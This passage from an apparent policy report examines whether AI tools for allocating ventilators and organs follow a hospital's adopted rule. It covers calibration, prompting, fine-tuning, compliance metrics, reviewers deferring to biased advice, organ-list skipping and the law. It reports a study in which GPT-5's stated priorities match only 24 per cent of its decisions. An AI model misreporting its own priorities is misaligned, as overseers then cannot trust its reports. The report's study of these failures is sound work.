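| Model with the guideline in its prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model answers the questions, code applies the guideline | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline, and using code added another five points. Code also lets a reviewer see exactly which question settled each case, so a patient who appeals can dispute that one answer.

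The results probably overstate the system's accuracy. Its developers ran the test, and the publisher of the guidelines wrote the cases to match the guidelines' questions. On two sets of cases from other researchers, accuracy was only 41 and 58 per cent, partly because the descriptions left out details needed to answer those questions. The system treats anything missing from the notes as absent, much as hospitals count a missing SOFA reading as normal, so a forgotten symptom can make a caller look less ill.

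Separating prediction from priority does not fix a bad prediction target. If a model predicts spending and the code uses the result as a measure of need, the code will rank undertreated patients too low. The separation also does not supply a good estimate of *q* when nearly everyone in the records received the treatment.

Accurate probabilities also matter more in a tool that ranks patients by *p − q* than in one that ranks them by risk, where poor calibration can be harmless. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* found that recent models were very good at ranking patients by their risk of an emergency, with an AUC between 0.95 and 0.99 on the clearest cases, but that most gave poorly calibrated probabilities.

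Suppose a model outputs the square of every true probability, so 0.50 becomes 0.25 and 0.90 becomes 0.81. The order of the four ventilator patients on *p* and on *q* stays the same, as does the AUC for each prediction, but the order of their gains changes.

| Patient | True gain | Gain from the distorted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.06 |

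C moves ahead of A, and the expected number of survivors falls by 0.10, even though the code applies the right rule. This is prediction error rather than value drift, because correct probabilities would fix the ranking.

A tool that makes a decision with a single cut-off, such as whether to send someone to an emergency department, is fairly simple to correct. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* proposes that local doctors review a sample of cases and say how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit. The hospital then picks the cut-off that gives the lowest weighted total of these two errors on those cases. This compensates for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, as long as the pattern stays the same. A rule based on *p − q* needs more work because the hospital has to correct both predictions.

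### Write the rule into the prompt

Telling a language model which rule to follow is much easier than building a separate ranking program, and it sometimes works well. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning. The researchers told the models how bad a missed emergency was compared with an unnecessary visit, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether their decisions matched the ratio.

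The GPT and DeepSeek models followed most of the ratios closely when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly responded to large changes in the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially when the ratio was extreme.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, measured how far an instruction moves a model towards its target. Their measure is equivalent to

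progress = ln(ratio after the instruction ÷ default ratio) / ln(target ratio ÷ default ratio)

A score of 0 means no change, 1 means the model reached the target, and a negative score means it moved the wrong way. Suppose a model by default treats a missed emergency as twice as bad as an unnecessary visit. The hospital asks for ten times, and the model moves to five. Its score is ln(2.5) / ln(5), or 0.57. It now refers patients with at least a 17 per cent chance of an emergency, but the hospital's rule sets the cut-off at 9 per cent. The model would therefore break the rule by sending home a patient with a 12 per cent chance.

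Yamin and colleagues tested older models than the other study, on four diagnosis tasks where the models could decline to decide. The models usually moved in the right direction, but with high reasoning GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings, and with minimal reasoning it did so in 25 per cent. Asking a model about its priorities was also unreliable. With minimal reasoning, the priorities GPT-5 reported were consistent with only 24 per cent of its decisions, while priorities inferred from its choices were consistent with 82 per cent.

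Giving the models the true probability of disease also made them more likely to commit to a diagnosis, as if the penalty for declining to decide had increased. A hospital that adds a better risk score to a prompt could therefore change the model's priorities as well as its information. Code that applies the rule to the score avoids this problem.

Different models can also interpret the same rule differently. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane asked three models to explain their choices using the principles that Persad and colleagues list. Given a choice between a 43-year-old with breast cancer and a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, GPT-4o chose the cancer patient and Gemini Advanced chose the patient with Alzheimer's, yet both gave favouring the worst off as a reason. Gemini counted its patient as worse off for being older,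 whereas the whole-life reading counts the younger patient as worse off. The models gave these reasons afterwards, so they may not explain the choices, but a prompt containing only "give priority to the worst off" can clearly be interpreted in more than one way.

Other parts of the prompt also affect the answer. In a demonstration described by Harvard Magazine, Kohane asked GPT-4 about growth hormone for a short boy. It recommended the treatment when asked to answer as a specialist, and gave reasons to refuse it when asked to answer as an insurer. *Geometry of Values* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini could mostly reverse its default preferences between values when told to, but did noticeably worse in Hindi than in other languages. Telling it to put honesty before justice reduced how often it did so from 64.5 to 61.8 per cent.

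A detailed protocol leaves less room for interpretation. In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues had a model sort simulated casualties into four groups. Without instructions, its decisions did not resemble any of three established protocols, and it tended to underestimate the severity of injuries. Putting a protocol in the prompt improved its accuracy, and adding worked examples improved it further. With two of the protocols, however, the model still classified too many people as needing immediate treatment when they could wait.

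None of these 2026 tests requires a model to choose who gets the last bed under a given rule, such as "save the most lives." Good results on emergency referrals are encouraging, but a hospital would still need to test the tool on its own past cases, including ones where plausible rules lead to different choices.

### Choose a kind of decision-maker to imitate

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a study done for the US military. The scenarios are built around six attributes: sticking to protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for current patients, rewarding good conduct (moral desert), and utilitarianism. Instead of giving the model a rule, they prompted it to decide like someone who is high or low in one of these attributes.

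Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, give an example in which a car injures a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. Without special instructions, the model chooses to treat the thief first, who is more badly hurt. When told to value moral desert highly, it chooses the other person first. This shows that a description of character can reverse a decision, but many hospitals would forbid that change.

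Hu and colleagues improved on simple instructions with a weighted vote. They told the model five times to be high in the attribute and five times to be low in it. They scored each option by the number of times the model chose it under the wanted instruction, minus the number of times it did so under the opposite one. With Llama 2 13B, describing the attribute raised accuracy from about 50 per cent to 80 per cent for high targets and 76 per cent for low ones, and the vote raised these to 83 and 86 per cent. But the vote did not help every model, and Falcon 7B's accuracy on high targets fell from 61 to 47 per cent.

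The vote can also pick an option that the model usually rejects when given the wanted instruction. Suppose the model chooses option X three times out of five when told to be fair and four times out of five when told to be unfair, and chooses option Y the other times. X scores 3 − 4 = −1 and Y scores 2 − 1 = 1, so Y wins even though the model chose X more often when told to be fair. The method finds the option most associated with fairness, which may not be the one a fair decision-maker would choose.

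In tests run with ALIGN, a system for comparing these methods, newer models given simple instructions had an average accuracy of 66 to 75 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent without instructions. The baseline is about 50 because each scenario has one right answer for a high target and another for a low one, and a model that isn't told the target gives the same answer to both. For utilitarianism, the attribute closest to saving the most lives, accuracy was 64 to 74 per cent. Three of the four models scored 83 per cent on sticking to protocol, but only three scenarios test it, so 83 per cent means five right answers out of six.

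These prompts could help developers study how models respond to different values, but they are a weak way to apply an adopted rule. Unlike a rule with weights or a strict order, "high fairness" and "high utilitarianism" do not specify how to resolve conflicts between the two.

### Train the model on human choices

Fine-tuning can make a model's choices more like those of the people it learns from, as it did for the four open models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on human decisions about allocating kidneys. But a decision tree, a flow chart that a computer fits to data, was slightly more accurate than the best of them, at 77.6 per cent against 76.7. The patients in this study differed only in age, drinking and number of dependents, so the language models' ability to read text was of little use. When the information is this simple, a hospital could get the same accuracy from a decision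 tree, which its committee can read and correct.

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because people disagree. If 70 out of 100 people choose patient A and 30 choose patient B, a tool that always gives the same answer can agree with at most 70 of them, however much it is trained. The models also failed to infer a person's preferences from a few of that person's decisions. They learned to express indecision, but missed more than three-quarters of the cases in which people chose to toss a coin.

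Fine-tuning on people's decisions teaches a model whatever considerations they used, including ones the rule forbids. If a hospital's rule excludes drinking as a factor, the stronger preference these models learned for lighter drinkers would be value drift.

A hospital could make a model follow its rule by training it on answers that follow that rule. But if the hospital can work out the right answer for thousands of cases, it can usually use that calculation to rank patients directly. Training makes more sense for the step before, in which a model reads doctors' notes and picks out the facts needed to apply the rule.

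### Measure whether the repair worked

Kohane proposed the Alignment Compliance Index (ACI) to measure how much an attempt at alignment changes a model:

ACI = (*C*_after − *C*_before) + λ(*P*_after − *P*_before)

*C* is the model's average agreement with a chosen standard, which in this study was one doctor's decisions. *P* is the average agreement between repeated runs of the same model. Both use kappa, which is negative when agreement is worse than chance. The constant λ is the weight given to *P* relative to *C*, and Kohane set it to 1. The table shows some of the results.

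| Change to the prompt | Model | *C* before and after | *P* before and after | ACI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added 100 of the doctor's decisions | GPT-4o | 0.17, 0.26 | −0.14, 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Added 100 of the doctor's decisions | Gemini Advanced | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Added 100 of the doctor's decisions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17, 0.05 | 0.09, −0.16 | −0.37 |
| Told to rank by quality-adjusted life years | GPT-4o | 0.17, 0.09 | −0.14, 1.00 | 1.07 |
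| Added 81 examples of a simple rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 |
| Added 81 examples of that rule with eye pain first | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.31, 0.31 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 |

The same 100 examples improved one model and made two others worse, so a hospital can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

The index can mislead. GPT-4o got the highest score when instructed to rank by quality-adjusted life years, because with λ at 1 the gain in consistency far outweighed the loss of agreement with the doctor. The score would have been negative only if λ were below about 0.07. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because Claude got it both for following a rule perfectly and for failing to learn a new one.

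These problems arise because the index measures change and adds together two things that a hospital needs to know separately. A hospital could compare the tool's answers with those of its adopted rule instead of the doctor's. It could also look first at *C*_after, because a tool can score above 1 on the combined index while following the rule less closely than before.

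## Clinicians, patients and regulators as checks on allocation tools

A hospital can fix a tool only after someone notices that it departs from the rule the hospital adopted. Most hospitals rely on the clinician who reads the tool's output to notice this and overrule it. In experiments, people often fail to overrule bad advice, although few of these experiments involve a scarce resource.

### Reviewers who adopt the error

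Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, showed 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians eight invented calls to a crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. For each call, participants chose to send medical help or, if they thought the man might turn violent, to call the police. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random. Some participants got no advice, and others got advice from a language model the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

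Participants without advice showed no significant bias. When the biased model recommended what to do, clinicians were about as susceptible to its bias as other participants. Their odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a White man, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 61 per cent. The odds ratio for Muslim men was 1.49.

The bias largely disappeared when the same model only flagged a call for risk of violence and left the decision open. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptive advice lets people keep their own judgement. Their strongest evidence is that a recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag had no detectable effect. The evidence on bias is weaker, because the odds ratios for Black men, 1.12 with flags and 1.54 with recommendations, have widely overlapping confidence intervals.

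*Owning Decisions* (2024) argues that descriptive advice is not neutral either. Suppose a screen shows each patient's chance of survival on a ventilator but recommends nobody. A doctor choosing between patients A and C sees 0.50 and 0.80 and will probably choose C, although A would gain more from the ventilator. The doctor made the decision, but the screen left out each patient's chance of survival without a ventilator, which the doctor needs to apply the rule of saving the most lives.

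Experience partly protects clinicians against a tool that is plainly wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Seeing the results later may not help much, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts AI suggestions.

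The radiologists could at least check each suggestion against the image. But a doctor who reviews an allocation tool may find every forecast correct and still miss the fault, which is in how the tool uses the forecasts.

### Advice on moral choices

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people conform to an AI's moral judgments, using 165 participants and dilemmas about sacrificing one life to save others. One group heard six actors on a video call give answers that most people would reject. Two other groups heard the answers from a supposed AI, which was actually a recording, either alone or with a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On the study's index, where a lower score means more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. These results are relevant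 to allocation tools because some people expect reviewers to resist a machine more firmly on moral questions than on medical ones.

Giving reasons made the AI nearly as persuasive as a unanimous group. This is awkward for hospitals that ask a language model to explain itself as a safeguard, since a fluent explanation may make a reviewer less likely to object. The effect may also depend on whether the advice is for or against an action. In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff found that AI and human advice shifted moral choices by similar amounts, but that advice against sacrificing someone reliably influenced choices while advice in favour had little effect.

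Results on kidney allocation are weaker. Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, falsely told some participants that an AI had assessed their values. Participants then made 20 choices between a patient who would live longer and one with more dependents. Participants given no assessment chose the longer-lived patient 45 per cent of the time. Those told that they cared more about life expectancy did so 56 per cent of the time, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056). Those told that they cared more about dependents did so 40 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be chance.

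In an earlier experiment by the same team, 91 participants made ten choices before they saw the false assessment, and the assessment had no detectable effect on their next ten choices. This is some reason to have reviewers record their own choice before they see the tool's. The evidence is weak, because the two experiments also differed in other ways and neither included advice about a particular patient.

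In *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave participants AI advice about kidney allocation. An AI whose values differed from the participant's had a larger overall effect on decisions than one with similar values. But when the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their decisions more often if its values were similar to their own. Both results can hold because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. For example, if it disagrees in 60 of 100 cases and changes the person's mind in 20% of them, it alters 12 decisions. If a similar AI disagrees in only 20 cases and changes the person's mind in 30% of them, it alters six.

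A tool with value drift may well resemble the second AI. It agrees with the doctor in the many cases where the rules give the same answer. This could make the doctor more willing to accept its answer in the few cases where the rules differ.

### One patient at a time

Even a reviewer who resists bad advice may find nothing to object to in a single patient's chart. If patient C has an 80 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator, a recommendation to provide one looks reasonable until the doctor also sees patient A's chart, both patients' chances of surviving without a ventilator, and the adopted rule.

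Other kinds of drift show up only across many decisions. Suppose a rule excludes sex as a criterion, but a tool choosing between equally placed men and women picks the woman 60 per cent of the time. A clinician who reviews 20 of these choices will typically see 12 go to women. A fair tool would pick 12 or more women about one time in four, so the clinician has no good reason to complain. If 100 clinicians each review 20 different choices, about 1,200 of the 2,000 will go to women, whereas a fair tool would almost never exceed 1,070. By combining the reviews, the hospital has overwhelming evidence of a problem that no clinician could have detected from 20 choices.

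When doctors reviewed the patients suggested by a care-management algorithm that predicted spending, their choices barely changed the share who were Black. A hospital therefore needs someone whose job is to examine the decisions as a group and who has the authority to suspend the tool.

### When staff depart from the rule

Reviewers can also overrule a tool that is following the adopted rule correctly. The best record of this comes from the United States, where organ procurement organisations skip patients on the ranked lists for kidneys, livers and lungs.

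The share of transplanted organs allocated by skipping patients higher on the waiting list rose from about one in 45 in 2018 to nearly one in five by 2024, according to *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (2026). *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate for livers rose from 5 per cent in 2019 to 18 per cent in 2024, and ranged from 2 to 39 per cent across procurement organisations. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), describes a kidney that went to a man 3,557 places below a patient who was in line for it.

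There is a respectable argument for skipping. Kidneys deteriorate while coordinators offer them to one centre after another, and a kidney that no centre accepts in time is wasted. *Fixing a Mismatch* (2025) holds that skipping makes moral sense if it saves organs that hospitals would otherwise discard. When it does, the patients higher on the list lose nothing.

*Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* (Yu, Husain and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument that kidneys are placed out of order because they are hard to place. It compared the two kidneys from each of 4,313 donors from 2020 to 2024, one placed in order and the other out of order. If a donor's kidneys were hard to place, the one placed in order should have been hard to place too, but patients near the top of the list usually accepted it.

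| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's median place on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, if started | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplanted before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Black recipients | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| White recipients | 50.9% | 55.4% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |

Survival didn't differ significantly between the two groups of recipients. But the kidney rule ranks people mainly by waiting time, and skipping moved kidneys towards people who had waited less. Skipping also reduces the value of the waiting-time credit that OPTN gave Black candidates to make up for the race term in kidney-function estimates.

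Yu and colleagues found that neither organ quality nor timing seemed to explain the decision to skip. In these pairs, procurement organisations typically began skipping at position 393 in 2020. By 2024 they began at position 28, long before position 100, a common threshold for calling a kidney hard to place. However, the out-of-order kidneys spent a median of 24.1 hours in cold storage, compared with 19.4 for the others, so some may have been running out of time.

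When a procurement organisation skips ahead in the allocation order, it offers the kidney to a centre it expects to accept, and that centre can give the kidney to any of its patients. Other centres may never learn that the kidney was available.

### The official response

HRSA, which oversees OPTN, rejects the claim that skipping saves organs. Its *Staying Compliant* points out that the share of unused organs rose along with skipping, and that procurement organisations that skip more tend to leave more organs unused. This doesn't prove that skipping is useless, since an organisation with many poor-quality organs might both skip more and leave more unused. Henson and colleagues also found no link between an organisation's rate of skipping and the number of livers transplanted from its donors, so the evidence against a large benefit is fairly consistent.

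In February 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) gave the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) until the end of March to produce a plan. Procurement organisations had been relying on a legal exception for organs that would otherwise go to waste. HRSA said that only transplant centres could use the exception, and only for a particular organ. It also complained that staff were recording their reasons under "other, specify" and making some offers by text message, which nobody could audit. OPTN had updated its list of reasons for refusing an organ only twice in 25 years.

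In July, Lynch (2025) refused OPTN's request for a threshold below which skipping would not trigger a review, and said that no level of skipping was acceptable (*HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*). Because there were too many cases to review one by one, HRSA told OPTN's compliance committee to look first for patterns in each organisation's record. This is also a better way to find drift, since an organisation can find an excuse for almost any single skip.

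HRSA then published a dashboard of skipping rates. The rate was 15.2 per cent in June 2025, down from 19 per cent for the whole of 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*. By the end of 2025, HRSA had also built compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations, according to its *A Year in Review* (2026). HRSA's sample report compares an organisation's skipping rate and stated reasons with national figures and shows how early in the ranking it began to skip.

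These checks depend on accurate records. In a December 2025 letter, HRSA raised concerns about "open offers", in which a centre accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup candidate. The procurement organisation typically changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to "no". An auditor would then read that the patient had turned down the organ, when in fact the centre had passed that patient over.

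At its January 2026 board meeting, OPTN discussed changing its allocation rule as well as enforcing it. For enforcement, it discussed routine audits and a definition under which every valid offer would be electronic, time-stamped and tied to a named candidate. It also discussed a faster official route for hard-to-place kidneys. If OPTN adopts that route, some of today's skipping will become part of the rule, with public eligibility limits. That seems right, because frequent overrides can mean that staff are ignoring a good rule or that the rule doesn't work in practice.

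### What patients can find out

A patient can challenge a ranking only if they know that it happened and what it was based on. HRSA's 2025 directive asked OPTN to record how many organs hospitals or coordinators had refused on each patient's behalf, and how many of those refusals were skips. The public dashboard tracks patterns by organisation and nationwide, so patients can see how common skipping is but not whether they were skipped.

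In 2026, Goldberg, Balicer and colleagues proposed in *NEJM AI* a label for AI tools called Values In the Model (VIM). In their example, a 60-year-old man has back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each procedure recommends a scan, while one tuned by an insurer recommends waiting. A doctor could defend either recommendation, and the patient can't see which interest is behind it.

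To produce the label, evaluators would run the system on a large library of cases in which values conflict. Doctors, patients, insurers and others would answer the same cases, and the label would show which group's majority the system usually agreed with. It would also disclose whether the developer had deliberately trained the system towards, say, more treatment or lower costs. Evaluators would need to replace the cases regularly, because published cases tend to end up in the training data of later models.

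A label like this would help a hospital choose between products, but it would not show that a tool follows the hospital's rule. A tool that "leans towards resource stewardship" might save the most lives, maximize life-years or just cut spending. The label would also be out of date as soon as the supplier changed the model or the hospital changed the prompt. For allocation, a more useful label would list how often the tool departs from a named rule, with the model version and the date of the test.

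Primc (2026), in *Beyond generic principles*, offers a framework for deciding how much explanation of a transplant tool is owed, and to whom. It first lists each use of AI in transplantation and the type of model behind it, then works out who has obligations to whom at that stage, and finally examines the particular tool against those obligations. Most stages centre on one patient and that patient's doctors, but allocation also affects other patients, because every organ given to one person is unavailable to another.

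An opaque model can be acceptable at one stage of allocation and not at another. Primc suggests that a patient deciding whether to accept an organ may consent to the use of an accurate but opaque model. When the model decides who is offered the organ, the other people on the list have not consented, and Primc would accept lower accuracy to get a ranking that people can explain. This could save fewer lives, so a committee whose goal is to save the most lives may not agree. Using a model to make the predictions and simple code to rank the patients reduces the conflict, because only the predictions stay opaque.

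Primc also warns that explaining one patient's prediction does not make the ranking auditable. A tool might correctly attribute C's 0.80 chance of survival to healthy kidneys and good blood pressure. But A's family needs to know why C ranked above A, which requires both patients' figures and the rule used to compare them. Privacy limits how much of C's record A's family can see, so an independent reviewer would have to make the comparison for them.

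### What the law requires

In December 2026, few laws require a tool to follow the rule that an institution has adopted.

| Law | Duties apply from | Must the tool follow the adopted rule? |
|---|---|---|
| US organ allocation regulation | Already in force | Yes, the written OPTN policy |
| US Section 1557 rule on decision tools | 1 May 2025 | No, it must not discriminate |
| EU AI Act, emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 | No, the duties concern risk, accuracy and human oversight |
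| EU AI Act, AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No, the same duties apply alongside device safety rules |
| US medical-device law | Already in force | No, the software must be safe and effective |

The organ regulation says that organs "shall be offered to potential recipients in accordance with policies" that OPTN has developed, which gave HRSA its grounds for acting against skipping. But the regulation requires following the policy as written. When the lung score gave type O candidates too few points, the system was applying the published formula correctly, so nobody had broken this regulation.

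Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health care that receives federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) expressly applied it to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that these include triage flowcharts as well as software. A SOFA-based ventilator protocol therefore counts. Since 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use the protected characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A court has since struck down the parts of the wider rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, and HHS announced in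 June 2026 that it would not enforce them, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people.

A tool can comply with Section 1557 without following the allocation rule a hospital has adopted. If the hospital's rule is to save the most lives, a tool that ranks patients by survival on the ventilator departs from that rule but violates Section 1557 only if a protected group loses out. Conversely, a severity score that includes age predicts deaths better than SOFA alone and so follows the hospital's rule more closely, but the hospital would have to examine it for age discrimination. A search for tools that use race would also have missed the care-management algorithm, which had no race input, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied to it.

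The EU AI Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. The legal duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament (2026) voted on 16 June to postpone these duties to 2 December 2027, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, as ComplexDiscovery reported. Organ allocation and care-management programmes are not emergency triage, though other parts of the Act may cover them. A score whose rules people wrote by hand, such as SOFA, probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

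Under the Act, hospitals will have to appoint qualified people to oversee each high-risk system. *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide for healthcare facilities, says that these people need the authority and the technical means to switch the system off, and that their training should address the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions uncritically. The experiments on reviewers suggest that training alone won't be enough. An overseer who examines one recommendation at a time could satisfy the oversight duty and still not notice that a tool follows the wrong rule.

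Medical-device law requires a product to be safe and to perform as its maker intends. AI built into devices has until 2 August 2028 to meet the EU's high-risk duties, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance firm. In the United States, a 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. One condition is that a health professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, which again relies on the individual reviewer. A regulator could hold a supplier to an allocation rule if the supplier named that rule as the product's intended purpose, but suppliers who sell to hospitals with different rules have little reason to name one.

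The hospital that adopts an allocation rule is mainly responsible for making sure its AI tool follows it. Tan, Modra and Hensman (2025), in *AI ethics for the everyday intensivist*, note that leaders of intensive care units have no dedicated ethical framework for buying AI tools, and that it may be unclear who is accountable when a tool underperforms. They suggest that existing safety and quality committees should receive reports on these tools. A hospital could also write the rule into the purchase contract, limit how often the tool may depart from it on the hospital's own test cases, and require the supplier to give notice before changing the model.
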